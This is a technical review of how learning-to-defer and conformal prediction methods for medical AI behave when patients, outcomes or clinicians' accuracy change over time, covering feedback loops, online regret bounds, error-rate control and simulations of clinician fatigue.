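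A model's AUC can fall after deployment whether patients' outcomes improve or worsen. If nobody received a beneficial treatment before and the model now directs it to high-risk patients, their outcomes improve and become more like those of low-risk patients, which lowers the AUC. If everyone received the treatment before and the model now withholds it from low-risk patients, the AUC also falls, because those patients do worse. Van Amsterdam and colleagues derived these patterns for a simple case with a yes-or-no patient characteristic and a past policy of treating either everyone or no one. They also proved that, in this setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has changed no outcomes, so stable calibration cannot show that a model is helping patients. For example, if 20% of a group had the outcome before deployment and 20% have it now, acting on the prediction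 made no difference to that group.

The loop can also corrupt the labels used to train later models. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this with 31,269 records from a Boston hospital's intensive care units, about 10% of them from patients who died. They assumed that when the model wrongly predicts death and the clinician believes it, the patient receives palliative care and dies, so they changed that patient's label from survival to death before the next update. Wrong predictions of survival did not change any labels, because those patients received treatment and died anyway.

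The model's false-positive rate on untouched test data rose with each update, although the researchers reset the threshold every time to hold the rate at 20% on the data they had. The AUC hardly changed because the model still ranked patients in much the same order, but the boundary between predicted death and predicted survival had shifted towards healthier patients. In a second simulation that followed the records through time, a model left unchanged since 1997 did worse than one updated every year on correct labels, but better than one updated every year on labels altered by the loop. Refitting to only the latest year's data, which earlier research had found best after a change of record system, was among the worst choices when the loop was present. The assumption that every believed false alarm ends in death is extreme, so the simulation shows the mechanism but not how fast it would operate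 in a real hospital.

Adam and colleagues also simulated clinicians who accepted only some of the model's predictions, and this scepticism reduced the damage considerably. A deferral rule removes that protection from the cases it leaves to the model, because the model's answer is always accepted. In screening, the same mechanism would reinforce missed cancers more than false alarms. When the model wrongly clears an exam, the archive records it as normal until a tumour appears, and a model retrained before then learns to clear more exams like it. A deferral rule refitted to the same archive would count the model's answer as correct and become less likely to defer similar exams.

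The change may even come from a different model. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine and the University of Michigan studied how deploying predictive models affects the later performance of those models and of others in the same hospital. They found that adjusting care in response to predictions can alter the conditions the models learned from, often for the worse (University of Michigan, *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*). For example, if a hospital introduces a sepsis alert that prompts earlier treatment, a deferral rule for kidney failure may start to receive patients unlike those in its training data, although nobody has changed the rule, its model or the clinicians who take its cases.

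## Theory: rules that keep learning after deployment

A hospital could update a deferral rule after every patient instead of leaving it unchanged until it fails. Online learning, the branch of machine learning that studies such updating, offers methods with proven guarantees. These guarantees depend on the feedback available after each decision, and the proofs often assume more feedback than a hospital has.

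### Regret

Researchers judge these methods by their regret, which is the loss a system builds up over T patients minus the loss that some benchmark would have built up on the same patients:

R(T) = total loss of the system − total loss of the benchmark

If each mistake counts as 1, a regret of 50 means 50 more mistakes than the benchmark. Regret is sublinear when it grows more slowly than the number of patients, so that the average regret per patient, R(T)/T, falls towards zero. The table shows two common rates, with all constants set to 1.

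| Patients | Extra mistakes at rate T^(2/3) | Per 100 patients | Extra mistakes at rate √T | Per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 32 | 3.2 |
| 8,000 | 400 | 5 | 89 | 1.1 |
| 125,000 | 2,500 | 2 | 354 | 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 |

At the slower rate, halving the average regret per patient takes eight times as many patients. Extra mistakes are also more frequent among early patients. If regret follows the T^(2/3) curve exactly, the system makes 100 extra mistakes on the first 1,000 patients and about 7 on the last 1,000 of a million. A system with zero regret can still perform badly if the benchmark it is compared with performs badly.

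### Learning only from the chosen action

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed for one-sided feedback. For each patient, the system receives their data and a list of available clinicians, then either gives a diagnosis itself or defers to one clinician. Afterwards it receives feedback only on whether the answer it used was right. It does not receive the true diagnosis or the answers others would have given.

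The method scores each possible action, either giving a particular diagnosis or deferring to a particular available clinician, with a weighted sum of the patient's data. With probability 1 − γ it takes the action with the highest score. With probability γ, the exploration rate, it picks from all the actions with equal probability. It then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the estimated loss. An action that had only a 5% chance of being chosen counts twenty times as much in this update, to make up for similar occasions when the system chose something else. This weighting makes the estimated loss correct on average, even for actions the rule usually avoids. If the rule has been avoiding a tired clinician, it can therefore still adjust when the clinician recovers.

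Dang and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at most a constant times

(B · N^(3/2) · ρ + 1) · T^(2/3)

N is the number of diagnoses and clinicians together, B limits the size of the weights, and ρ reflects the size of the inputs. The benchmark is the single linear rule that would have done best over the whole period. With two diagnoses and one clinician, N is 3. If B is also 3, which is enough to express the best choice for any one patient, and ρ is at its minimum of 1, the factor is about 16.6. Even if the unstated constant is only 1, the bound then exceeds the number of patients until the system has seen about 4,600 of them, so it guarantees nothing before then. Worst-case bounds tend to be loose and the method may learn much faster, but a hospital cannot use the theorem to predict how the system will do in its first year.

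The √T rate requires a further, very restrictive condition. Each diagnosis has a score equal to its probability, and each available clinician has a score equal to one minus the expected cost of deferring to them. For every patient, one diagnosis or clinician must hold at least 1 − 1/√T of the total score, which is 99% for 10,000 patients. But the diagnoses' scores add up to 1 and a clinician's score cannot exceed 1, so no clinician can hold more than half of the total. The condition can therefore hold only if one diagnosis is nearly certain and every available clinician has a score near zero. A radiologist who costs nothing and is right 85% of the time has a score of 0.85, which limits any diagnosis to 1/1.85, or 54%, of the total. Dang and colleagues call the condition a theoretical low-noise regime and do not claim that their test data meet it. For a clinic with competent clinicians, the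 T^(2/3) rate is the relevant one.

None of the tests involved patients. In the hardest one, the system sorted 100,000 news articles into four topics with three simulated experts. Each expert was always right on two topics and guessed on the other two, and its two topics gradually changed during the run. The experts were mostly right on the articles the system sent them, and the system's own accuracy rose. Another test, in which the experts did not change, used human labels for small photographs, to which the researchers added noise. The system was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for a rule that deferred whenever the classifier's confidence fell below 0.5.

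### What a fixed benchmark leaves out

Suppose a model is right on 78% of cases throughout, while the clinician is right on 90% of the first 5,000 cases and, after a change of staff, on 60% of the next 5,000. Always deferring gives 75% correct decisions and never deferring gives 78%, so the best fixed rule never defers and makes 2,200 mistakes. A rule that defers on the first 5,000 cases and then stops makes 1,600. A system with zero regret against the best fixed rule could therefore make 600 avoidable mistakes.

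The problem is smaller if the rule's inputs record the change. Dang and colleagues allow the date or the state of the system to be an input, so a fixed rule can still respond to time, much as Mou and colleagues' rule responds to radiologists' fatigue. But because the scores are linear, if the date is the only input that reflects change, a rule that stops sending a given kind of patient to a particular clinician can never start again.

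When clinicians change for reasons that the inputs do not record, the theorem does not apply as stated. The proof requires a single linear rule that reaches the lowest possible training loss for every patient at once. If no such rule exists, the bound gains a term that may grow in proportion to the number of patients. The proof also requires the sequence of patients, staffing and clinician accuracy to be fixed in advance, regardless of what the system does. That assumption fails if heavy deferral tires the radiologists.

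Dang and colleagues show that no method achieves sublinear regret against a stricter benchmark, in which the rule can change for each patient and is chosen with the diagnosis already known. If diagnoses were coin flips and the clinicians were always wrong, this benchmark would have no errors, while any real system would be wrong at least half the time.

### Random exploration with patients

In the version with the T^(2/3) guarantee, the exploration rate for patient number t is t^(−1/3), capped at one half. That is 10% for the thousandth patient and 1% for the millionth. About 148 of the first 1,000 patients would therefore receive a randomly drawn action. With two diagnoses and one clinician to choose from, about 49 of them would go to the clinician and about 99 would get a random diagnosis. A woman with an obviously suspicious mammogram would be as likely as anyone else to be randomly diagnosed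 as "normal".

A hospital would probably not accept this. Clinical trials also assign patients at random, but with consent and when doctors are unsure which option is better. In *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) treat online experimentation in healthcare as too unsafe and learn only from stored records.

A hospital may be able to get much of the same information at less risk by having clinicians read a random sample of the cases the model keeps. Dang and colleagues' system has to try out diagnoses because it never receives the true one. Where a biopsy or follow-up establishes the diagnosis, only the clinician's answer is missing, and these audits can supply it. The hospital can act on the more cautious of the two answers, so only the extra reading is assigned at random, not the diagnosis. Auditing 5% of 10,000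 kept cases would take 500 readings. Dang and colleagues' regret bounds do not cover this design.

### Hidden regimes and experts who change together

Another way to avoid random exploration is to infer how unconsulted experts are performing from the other data the system receives. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this with L2D-SLDS, a system that forecasts a number. In each round, it issues either its own forecast or an expert's, and the loss is the squared error plus a fee if it used an expert's. The system receives the true value after every round, but it receives an expert's forecast only when it consults that expert.

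The underlying model has three hidden parts. A shared state moves all the experts' forecasts together, each expert has a private state, and a regime, such as normal or unusual demand, governs how these states develop. Developers fit the model to an archive of every available expert's past forecasts and the actual outcomes. After deployment, the fitted parameters stay fixed, but the system updates its estimate of the current states and regime, and the weight it gives to each of several candidate models.

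When the system consults expert A and receives the forecast d_A where it expected μ_A, it also revises what it expects from expert B:

new μ_B = μ_B + [cov(A, B) / var(A)] · (d_A − μ_A)

For example, suppose clinicians A and B each estimate how many days a patient will stay in hospital. Each estimate has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 3. If A's estimate is 2 days higher than expected, the system can update its prediction for B without consulting B. B's expected estimate rises by 3/4 × 2 = 1.5 days, and its variance falls from 4 to 4 − 3²/4 = 1.75. The system then chooses the option with the lowest expected loss.

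Montreuil and colleagues compare the system with a benchmark that can choose a different action every round, using only the information available to the system. Under their conditions, regret grows as √T, with no explicit penalty for each change of the best expert. This is a much stronger guarantee than low regret against one fixed rule, and it needs stronger assumptions. At least one candidate model must be very accurate, and either the true values must indicate which expert is currently better or the archive must contain enough information to identify the inaccurate candidates. For instance, if outcomes are clearly higher in one regime than in another, the system can infer from them which regime holds and so which expert to prefer.

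A screening programme violates the feedback assumption because the true disease status of most women it clears is not confirmed. Frozen parameters are another weakness, since a new scanner or a pandemic may create a regime unlike any in the archived data. The proof also assumes that consulting an expert changes the information available to the system but not the outcome being forecast. In medicine, however, the choice of decision-maker can change the treatment and hence the outcome.

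L2D-SLDS was tested on three forecasting series, Delhi, Jena and Melbourne, none of them clinical. The experts for each series were four ridge regressions, which are simple statistical models. L2D-SLDS had a lower average cost than eight competing methods on all three series. On Jena its cost was 2.50, against 2.77 for the next-best method. The gap was smaller on Delhi, at 0.954 against 0.966, where consulting an expert carried a fee and the system consulted one on only 8 of 472 rounds. Replacing its choice rule with two forms of random exploration raised the cost on Jena to 2.77 and 3.07. In simulated data with known regime switches, allowing for the switches cut the cost by 43%.

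### Planning deferral over a course of treatment

A deferral decision can affect what later happens to the same patient. The method of Joshi and colleagues, Sequential Learning-to-Defer, takes this into account by comparing deferral now with deferral one step later. It defers when

P( V(model now) < V(clinician now) − c ) > τ

V is the expected total reward over the rest of the treatment, allowing for later deferrals; c is the penalty for deferring; and τ is a safety threshold.

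To estimate this probability, the developers use stored records of how patients responded to each treatment. They estimate the response separately for each time step because it may change as treatment goes on. The records leave some uncertainty, so the developers draw many plausible versions of the response. For each version, they work backwards from the last step, comparing treatment by the model with deferral. If deferral does better in 80 of 100 versions, the estimated probability is 0.8, so the rule defers when τ is 0.7. The rule can defer while a patient is still well if the model's treatment is likely to cause harm later.

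This method measures time from the start of each patient's treatment and assumes that future patients will go through the same sequence of changes as past ones. It can account for a virus that tends to become resistant in the second year of treatment, because the records already contain that pattern. The rule does not learn after deployment, so developers must refit it to account for a drug that reaches the clinic after the records end.

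Joshi and colleagues tested it on a diabetes simulator and on HIV records. The simulator followed ten adolescents over 24 hours as each patient's physiology gradually turned into another's. The HIV data came from 32,960 patients, followed for 14 years on average. In the first HIV study, deferring meant switching from a first-line drug combination to the second-line treatment in the guidelines. In the second, it meant switching to a first-line treatment that clinicians had chosen for a different subtype of the virus. The table shows the value each policy reached, where higher is better, and how often it deferred.

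| Policy | Diabetes simulator | HIV, first study | HIV, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential Learning-to-Defer | 36.9 (40%) | 14.8 (34%) | 8.8 (46%) |
| Same method, assuming constant dynamics | 34.3 (100%) | 11.0 (63%) | 4.3 (32%) |
| Clinician policy alone | 34.2 | 14.1 | 5.6 |
| Model policy alone | 13.2 | 5.8 | 3.3 |

Allowing for change improved the results in all three cases. On the simulator, the version that assumed constant dynamics ended up deferring at every step. A version that optimized only the next reward reached 36.8, so the gain came more from modelling the changing physiology than from planning ahead. The advantage over the clinician policy in the first HIV study is uncertain because the margins of error overlap. The diabetes "clinician" was a learned policy, and no patient received treatment under any of these rules.

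### Acting under an error budget

A hospital may care less about total loss than about keeping errors below a fixed limit. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* describes StratCP, which restricts how many patients a model acts on to keep the false discovery rate within such a limit. This rate is the expected share of wrong answers among the cases on which the model acts. StratCP needs past cases with known diagnoses, called calibration cases, but does not retrain the model.

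For the theory of the selection step, Jin, Moon and Zitnik, in *From predictions to error-controlled decisions*, refer to work by Jin and Candès from 2023. In the usual form of the calculation, each new patient gets a p-value:

p = (1 + number of past cases on which the model was wrong and at least as confident) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of calibration cases. If n is 999 and the model was wrong with at least this much confidence in three of them, p is 0.004. For a batch of m new patients and a 5% budget, the method finds the largest k such that k patients have p-values of at most 0.05 × k/m. If 40 of 100 new patients have p-values of 0.02 or less, k can be 40, because 0.05 × 40/100 = 0.02. The model then acts on those 40. It should be this confident and wrong on about 100 × 0.02 = 2 of the 100 patients, which is 5% of the 40 it acts on.

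The other patients go to a clinician, along with a short list of possible diagnoses. The list comes from conformal prediction, which outputs sets of answers designed to contain the truth at a chosen rate. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) gives the example of a set {B, D} at the 95% level, meaning that the disease is B or D with 95% probability. Conformal papers call the rate at which sets contain the truth "coverage", which is different from the share of cases a model handles. Deferred patients are harder than average, so StratCP calibrates their sets only on past cases it would also have deferred.

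With 39 eye conditions and a 5% error limit, StratCP acted on about 119 patients with an error rate of 4.8%, compared with about 98 patients and 4.0% for standard conformal prediction. For a mutation in brain tumours, StratCP's error rate was 4.6%, while the standard method's was 9.6%, above the limit. These results come from stored images.

Unlike learning to defer, StratCP never compares the model with the clinician, so it may defer a case that the clinician is more likely to get wrong than the model is. The error budget also has to suit the disease. Cancer is rare enough in screening that a system that cleared every mammogram would meet a 5% budget.

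### Error control when patients change

StratCP's guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the past and new patients, taken together, were equally likely to arrive in any order. A new patient's rank among the past cases then depends only on chance, which makes the p-value valid. Independent draws from an unchanging distribution are exchangeable, but drift violates the assumption because later patients differ systematically from earlier ones.

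A new scanner could make the model overconfident, so that it is wrong but confident enough to act on 4 of every 100 new patients instead of 2. If the system still acts on 40, its error rate on those cases is 10%, twice the budget, and the old calibration cases would not reveal the increase. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* reports such a failure across cohorts, where sets meant to contain the right subtype of pancreatic cancer 95% of the time did so only about 85% of the time. Zitnik Lab asks for calibration cases from the setting where the system will run, which addresses differences between hospitals but not later drift.

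Gibbs and Candès (2021) proposed adaptive conformal inference for data that drift. It adjusts the working error level α_t after every patient:

α_(t+1) = α_t + η · (α − err_t)

The target error rate is α, err_t is 1 if the set missed the true diagnosis and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. With a 5% target and η = 0.01, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0095 and makes the next sets larger. A hit raises α_t by 0.0005, so 19 hits cancel one miss. If the model acts only when its set contains a single diagnosis, larger sets send more patients to clinicians.

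The guarantee follows from this update rule. The set contains every diagnosis when α_t drops below 0, so it cannot miss, and it is empty when α_t rises above 1, so it must miss. α_t therefore stays close to the range from 0 to 1, which keeps the long-run ratio of hits to misses at about 19 to 1 for any sequence of patients. Over T patients, the share of misses differs from the target by at most (1 + η)/(ηT). With η = 0.01, this limit is about 10 percentage points after 1,000 patients and 1 point after 10,000.

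A long-run average can hide a bad period. If a clinic sees 12,000 patients a year, and its prediction sets miss the truth for 20% of the 2,000 winter patients and 2% of the other 10,000, it has 600 misses, or exactly 5%. Later versions of the method run several step sizes side by side and favour those that have recently worked well, so they can recover faster after a change. Their guarantees over shorter windows typically bound regret in a loss related to the error level, but do not cap the share of errors in any particular month.

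Errors can also be concentrated among the patients on whom the model acts. With two possible diagnoses, a prediction set that contains both is never wrong. If 80% of patients get such a set and go to a clinician, an overall error rate of 5% comes entirely from the remaining 20%, so the model is wrong on a quarter of the cases it keeps. Adaptive conformal inference in its basic form does not correct for this selection. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) does so by recalibrating for the patients with small sets, and StratCP uses a different method to control errors among the cases it acts on.

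The same averaging affects rare diseases. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) explains that a method can reach its overall target by including the true diagnosis more often than necessary for common diseases and too seldom for rare ones. Calibrating each diagnosis separately fixes this for exchangeable data, but it needs enough cases of each. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) shows how easily a diagnosis can have too few, using skin images and a maximum severe-error rate of 5%. The system passed overall and for melanoma, where the upper limit on the error rate from 302 cases was 4.88%. Squamous cell carcinoma had only 42 cases and an upper limit of 21.56%, so the method refused to certify it. Even with no errors, 42 cases would give an ordinary 95% upper limit of about 7%.

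Adaptive conformal inference also requires checking after each patient whether the prediction set contained the true label. *Reliable Multi-Label Learning via Conformal Predictor and Random Forest for Syndrome Differentiation* points out that in diagnosis, the truth may emerge only after a period of treatment, too late for online updating. If outcomes take two years to arrive, the working level α_t is adjusted using patients seen two years ago. One-sided feedback, where only some cases are checked, is worse than delay. If a hospital updates only on checked cases, it controls the error rate only among those cases. If it counts unchecked cases as correct, each one raises α_t by 0.0005, so 100 in a row raise it from 5% to 10%. The sets then shrink, and the model acts on more patients whose outcomes nobody checks.

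## Simulations: clinicians whose accuracy changes over time

A hospital rarely knows how a clinician would have judged the cases its model did not defer. In a simulation, researchers generate the clinician's answer to every case, so they can measure exactly how much worse a deferral rule performs when the clinician's accuracy changes. Few studies have tested deferral rules this way. They differ mainly in the assumed cause of the change, such as the time of day, the number of cases already read or the arrival of a different clinician.

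### A rule that follows the clock

Expert-Drift-Adapted Learning to Defer (EDA-L2D), the method of Mou and colleagues, implements the time-dependent rule. The system defers when the clinician's chance of being right at that time is at least as high as the model's. Time here means position in a sequence, such as the tenth case of a working day.

The simpler of its two versions has a separate deferral output for each time step, while all steps share the same diagnosis outputs. If a day has ten steps, the network has ten deferral outputs, and each learns only from the clinician's answers at its own step. This version applies Mozannar and Sontag's loss at each step, so with enough data it leads to the best choice at each one. It has no output for an eleventh step, so it can only reuse the tenth.

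The other version uses a recurrent neural network, which carries a running summary of earlier steps, called its state:

state at step t = ψ(state at step t − 1, features of case t, whether the clinician was right at step t − 1)

Here ψ is a function the network learns, and the decision to defer depends on the state. In training, the final input is always available, because the training data contain the clinician's answer to every case. After deployment, only deferred cases show whether the clinician was right, so when the system keeps a case, it reuses the most recent result.

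Mou and colleagues tested both versions on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital with labels for 14 findings, such as fractures. They simulated a radiologist whose accuracy rose and fell over a five-day week, following curves from a study of tired radiology residents. One curve described a general cohort and the other an emergency-department cohort.

The fatigue study gave only the shape of the curves, because it measured how closely residents' draft reports matched the final ones, not how often the residents were right. Mou and colleagues therefore stretched each curve to run from 69.5% to 88.5% accuracy. That range is the spread among three radiologists across five findings, not a change observed in one radiologist over a week. Even so, the drift was too small to change the deferral decision during the week. The researchers then doubled the differences between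 weekdays and multiplied the swings within each day by six in the general cohort and by three in the emergency cohort, keeping accuracy between 50% and 100%. In the general cohort, a dip of 3 points below the day's average became a dip of 18 points. They call the result a stress test, not an estimate of how radiologists perform.

The table gives the AUC (also written AUROC) of the whole system, averaged over all findings and time steps.

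| Rule | General, one model per weekday | Emergency, one model per weekday | General, one model for the week | Emergency, one model for the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning to defer | 0.792 | 0.774 | 0.791 | 0.770 |
| One deferral output per step | 0.837 | 0.807 | 0.835 | 0.804 |
| Recurrent version | 0.836 | 0.806 | 0.830 | 0.795 |

With one model per weekday, the ordinary rule already adapts to differences between Monday and Friday, so the gains in the first two columns come from adapting to changes within the day. Both versions of EDA-L2D kept more cases as the radiologist tired and deferred more when the radiologist's accuracy was high, while the ordinary rule deferred at a nearly constant rate.

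The gains were largest on findings that the model alone detects poorly. For fractures in the general cohort, the AUC rose from 0.736 to 0.809 with one output per step. The simulation probably exaggerates this, because at any step the simulated radiologist is equally accurate on all 14 findings, however hard they are to see. When the curve reaches 100%, the radiologist detects every fracture, including the faintest.

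The patient population also stayed fixed. The researchers shuffled the X-rays before assigning them to time steps, so morning and evening cases were equally difficult on average. In a real emergency department, patients who arrive at night may be sicker than those who arrive in the morning. A rule fitted to real records would have to distinguish errors caused by a radiologist's fatigue from errors caused by harder cases, and this experiment does not test whether EDA-L2D can do that.

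### A learned pattern or live feedback

Mou and colleagues also used the error patterns of real people, though not clinicians. In the CIFAR-10H dataset, 2,571 online workers each labelled 200 small photographs of things such as cats and trucks. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of the session for only 18 workers. The researchers chose three of these whose accuracy followed a clear pattern. Worker 454 was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Worker 1004 had a short lapse and recovered, and worker 54 improved at first and declined later. The researchers condensed each worker's session into an accuracy curve of 50 steps and simulated answers from it.

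| Simulated worker | Ordinary learning to defer | Recurrent version without feedback | Recurrent version with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 90.38% | 93.34% | 93.70% |
| 1004 | 91.51% | 93.62% | 93.66% |
| 54 | 93.93% | 94.80% | 94.84% |

Without feedback, the network is not told whether the worker was right, but it can still learn when in a session accuracy usually falls. That pattern accounts for most of the gain, and removing feedback reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points. If radiologists tired in the same way every day, a hospital could learn the pattern from its archive and would hardly need live results. That would help because biopsy results usually arrive long after the shift has ended.

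Delay reduced the value of feedback more than inaccuracy did. For worker 454, delivering results only every ten steps cut the benefit of feedback from 0.36 to 0.15 points, while reversing 30% of the results at random left a benefit of 0.27 points. Random errors partly average out, but the worker may have changed since an old result was recorded.

Feedback became more useful when the worker departed from the pattern in the training data. In one test, the researchers lowered the worker's accuracy by 15 points for five steps and then restored it. During the dip, feedback added 0.39 points for worker 1004, compared with 0.03 points without a dip. The system's advantage over the ordinary rule still shrank from 2.15 to 0.74 points. It would have been 0.35 points without feedback, so feedback recovered only about a fifth of the loss.

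The recurrent version could also do worse than the ordinary rule. When the researchers extended the sequence by ten steps and lowered worker 54's accuracy by 10 points, it fell 1.58 points behind. The simpler version, which repeated its last deferral output, stayed 0.20 points ahead. With worker 454, the recurrent version led by at least 5.7 points in every extended test.

A system also loses feedback on clinicians when it stops deferring to them. Suppose a clinician gets a deferred case wrong and the system then keeps nearly every case. Its record of the clinician's last result stays at "wrong", even if the clinician has since taken a break and recovered. A system that defers 2% of cases gets only 20 clinician results per 1,000 patients. For a clinician who is right 70% of the time, an accuracy estimate from 20 results has a standard error of about 10 points, so the system could barely distinguish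 that clinician from one who is back at 90%.

A learned daily pattern solves this problem only for recoveries that come at the usual hour, such as after lunch. For other recoveries, Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally just to gather results, as the online method in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* does.

### Workload that the rule itself creates

In these simulations, the clinician tires at the same hour however many cases the system defers. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, made fatigue depend on the number of deferred cases instead. Their system, FALCON, keeps a workload count ρ that starts at 0, rises by 1 with each deferral and stays the same when the model keeps a case. The clinician's accuracy first improves during a warm-up and then declines:

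w(ρ) = w_start + (w_peak − w_start) · (ρ / ρ_peak)², up to ρ_peak

w(ρ) = w_floor + (w_peak − w_floor) / (1 + exp(k · (ρ − ρ_mid))), after ρ_peak

The decline is half complete at ρ_mid, and k sets how steep it is. For example, a clinician might start at 85% accuracy, peak at 95% after 5 cases and decline towards a floor of 65%, with ρ_mid at 40 and k at 0.1. Their accuracy would be about 91% after 20 cases, 80% after 40 and 69% after 60.

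Deferring a case makes the clinician less accurate on later patients. Suppose the clinician has read 20 cases, and 20 hard cases that need a human are still to come. The next case is moderately difficult, and on such cases the model is right 85% of the time. The clinician's accuracy at this point is 91.4%, so an ordinary rule would defer the case, for a gain of 91.4 − 85 = 6.4 points. But the clinician would then read each of the 20 hard cases one place later in the shift, and the losses on them would total 91.4 − 80 = 11.4 points. The net effect is the same as if the clinician read the extra case last, at 80% accuracy. That is below the model's 85%, so the model should keep the case.

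FALCON learns to make such trade-offs by reinforcement learning, through trial and error over many simulated shifts with a reward for each correct decision. Its inputs are the image and the workload count. Each training shift uses a different fatigue curve, drawn at random from set ranges, so the system needs no fitting to a particular clinician. However, FALCON does not receive the clinician's results, so it cannot detect during a shift whether someone is tiring unusually fast.

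The hospital sets a lower and an upper limit on the share of cases that go to the clinician. During training, a penalty on deferral grows while the share is above the upper limit, and another penalty pushes the share up when it is below the lower limit. Limits of 55% and 65%, for example, produce coverage of about 40%. The limits apply to the average over many shifts, so they do not guarantee that any one clinician's workload stays below the maximum.

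Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four other deferral methods. The score in the table is the average accuracy over all levels of coverage (the area under the accuracy-coverage curve).

| Images | Simulated clinicians | FALCON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaoyang (colon tissue) | range of fatigue curves | 84.13 | 83.24 |
| MiceBone (collagen fibres) | range of fatigue curves | 86.08 | 84.61 |
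| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | little fatigue | 79.70 | 77.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | normal fatigue | 76.20 | 71.56 |
| CIFAR-100 | rapid fatigue | 71.68 | 67.49 |

The gains on the two biomedical datasets are modest, at 0.9 and 1.5 points. Three pathologists had labelled the Chaoyang images, but the researchers used the majority label as the truth and generated the clinician's errors at random. In the CIFAR-100 rows, FALCON had not been trained on the specific fatigue pattern. Dividing the cases was no better than leaving them all to one decision-maker when the clinician stayed accurate throughout, but it helped when the clinician tired, because the model could then take some of the cases.

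Memory of earlier cases did not explain FALCON's lead. Zhang and colleagues gave an ordinary deferral method the same kind of memory as FALCON but not its planning. The added memory improved the method's accuracy when it deferred few cases and reduced it when it deferred many.

In a further test, the clinician's accuracy followed a published curve for radiologists reading mammograms on film. The radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON again did better than the other methods. The clinician's answers were still simulated and the images showed colon tissue, although Zhang and colleagues present the test under the heading of human studies.

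EDA-L2D and FALCON can give opposite estimates of the same radiologist's fatigue. Late on an afternoon with few deferrals, a rule based on time of day gives a high estimate, while FALCON gives a low one because its deferral count is low. FALCON does not include the radiologist's other work that day. It also does not model recovery during a shift, so a lunch break does not change its estimate. Each simulation has its own cause of fatigue built in, so neither can show which cause better describes real radiologists.

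### A clinician the rule has never met

*Learning to Defer to a Population* describes an older method that handles a change of clinician. Besides the image, its deferral rule takes a context set, a small set of cases that the available clinician has recently judged and whose true diagnoses are known. A new radiologist could produce this set by reading some old exams before their first shift.

The researchers tried two ways of using the context set. One starts from a rule for the average clinician and adjusts it with a few steps of further training on the context set. The other trains a network to turn any context set into a short numerical description of the clinician, which the deferral rule then uses without further training. A refinement gives more weight to past cases that resemble the current one, since a clinician who is mediocre overall may still be excellent on one kind of lesion.

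In a small simulation, a deferral rule built for the average clinician sent too many cases to the worst expert and too few to the best, because it deferred the same cases whoever was available. The three experts were right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time, an average of 59%, and the model could only guess on one group of cases. The adaptive rule deferred no cases to the worst expert and deferred that entire group to the best.

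For a test on medical data, the researchers used HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images in seven classes, with context sets of 140 images. Each synthetic expert was always right on one class and right with probability p on the others. Half of the experts in the final test were new to the system. The adaptive rule beat the average-based one most clearly when p was low and the experts had different strengths, and its advantage shrank as the experts became more alike.

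On everyday photographs, the network almost stopped deferring when the context set was missing, and coverage rose to nearly 99%. *Learning to Defer to a Population* calls this safe behaviour when nothing is known about the expert. In a clinic, it would be safe only if the model were good enough to decide almost every case alone. A newly hired doctor with no record would also receive hardly any cases, and so would have little chance to build one.

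The experts in these tests did not change over time, and the paper leaves experts who change after training to future work. A hospital could refresh the context set, but a set of 140 cases can track a change over months but not one that comes and goes within a morning. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) reduces the data needed for training by generating the missing expert labels from as few as 20 real ones per expert. Its experts are also synthetic, and its images show everyday objects, clothing and traffic signs.

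### When the mix of deferred cases changes the reader

All of these simulations assume that a clinician's accuracy on a case does not depend on which other cases the rule defers. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption with human participants. They first showed that deferral rules tend to send a skewed mix of cases. In a set of chest X-rays, about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. At 90% coverage, meaning that about 10% of all cases were deferred, three deferral methods sent 38% to 48% of the collapsed-lung cases to the human. If 3.2% of arriving X-rays show a collapsed lung and the rule defers 45% of those, collapsed-lung cases make up about 14% of the deferred cases.

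The researchers then asked 226 people, recruited online, to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. They told the participants that an AI model had deferred these images. One group saw equal numbers of each kind, another saw 90% smooth galaxies, and the third saw 10%, all drawn from the same pool of images. Participants were right about smooth galaxies 72% of the time when the mix was even, 62% when most galaxies were smooth and 79% when few were. They also did worse on galaxies that were not smooth when those were the majority. Overall accuracy was 75% with the even mix but 65% and 66% with the uneven ones, because most of the images in the uneven mixes were of the kind participants did worse on.

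Accuracy stayed level through the session, so fatigue does not explain the difference. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt correct answers after a long run of identical ones. In an exploratory analysis, participants in the uneven groups who changed their answer after a long run were more often wrong than those who changed after a short one.

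Radiologists also read differently when the mix of cases changes, but in the one comparable study they leaned towards the answer that had become more common, whereas the galaxy participants leaned towards the rare one. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three breast radiologists reread 758 mammograms from Swedish screening. Half were from women with cancer, a far higher share than in routine screening. Without AI support, the radiologists recalled 81% of the women with cancer, compared with 61% when the exams were first read in routine screening. They cleared only 67% of the healthy women, compared with 98% before.

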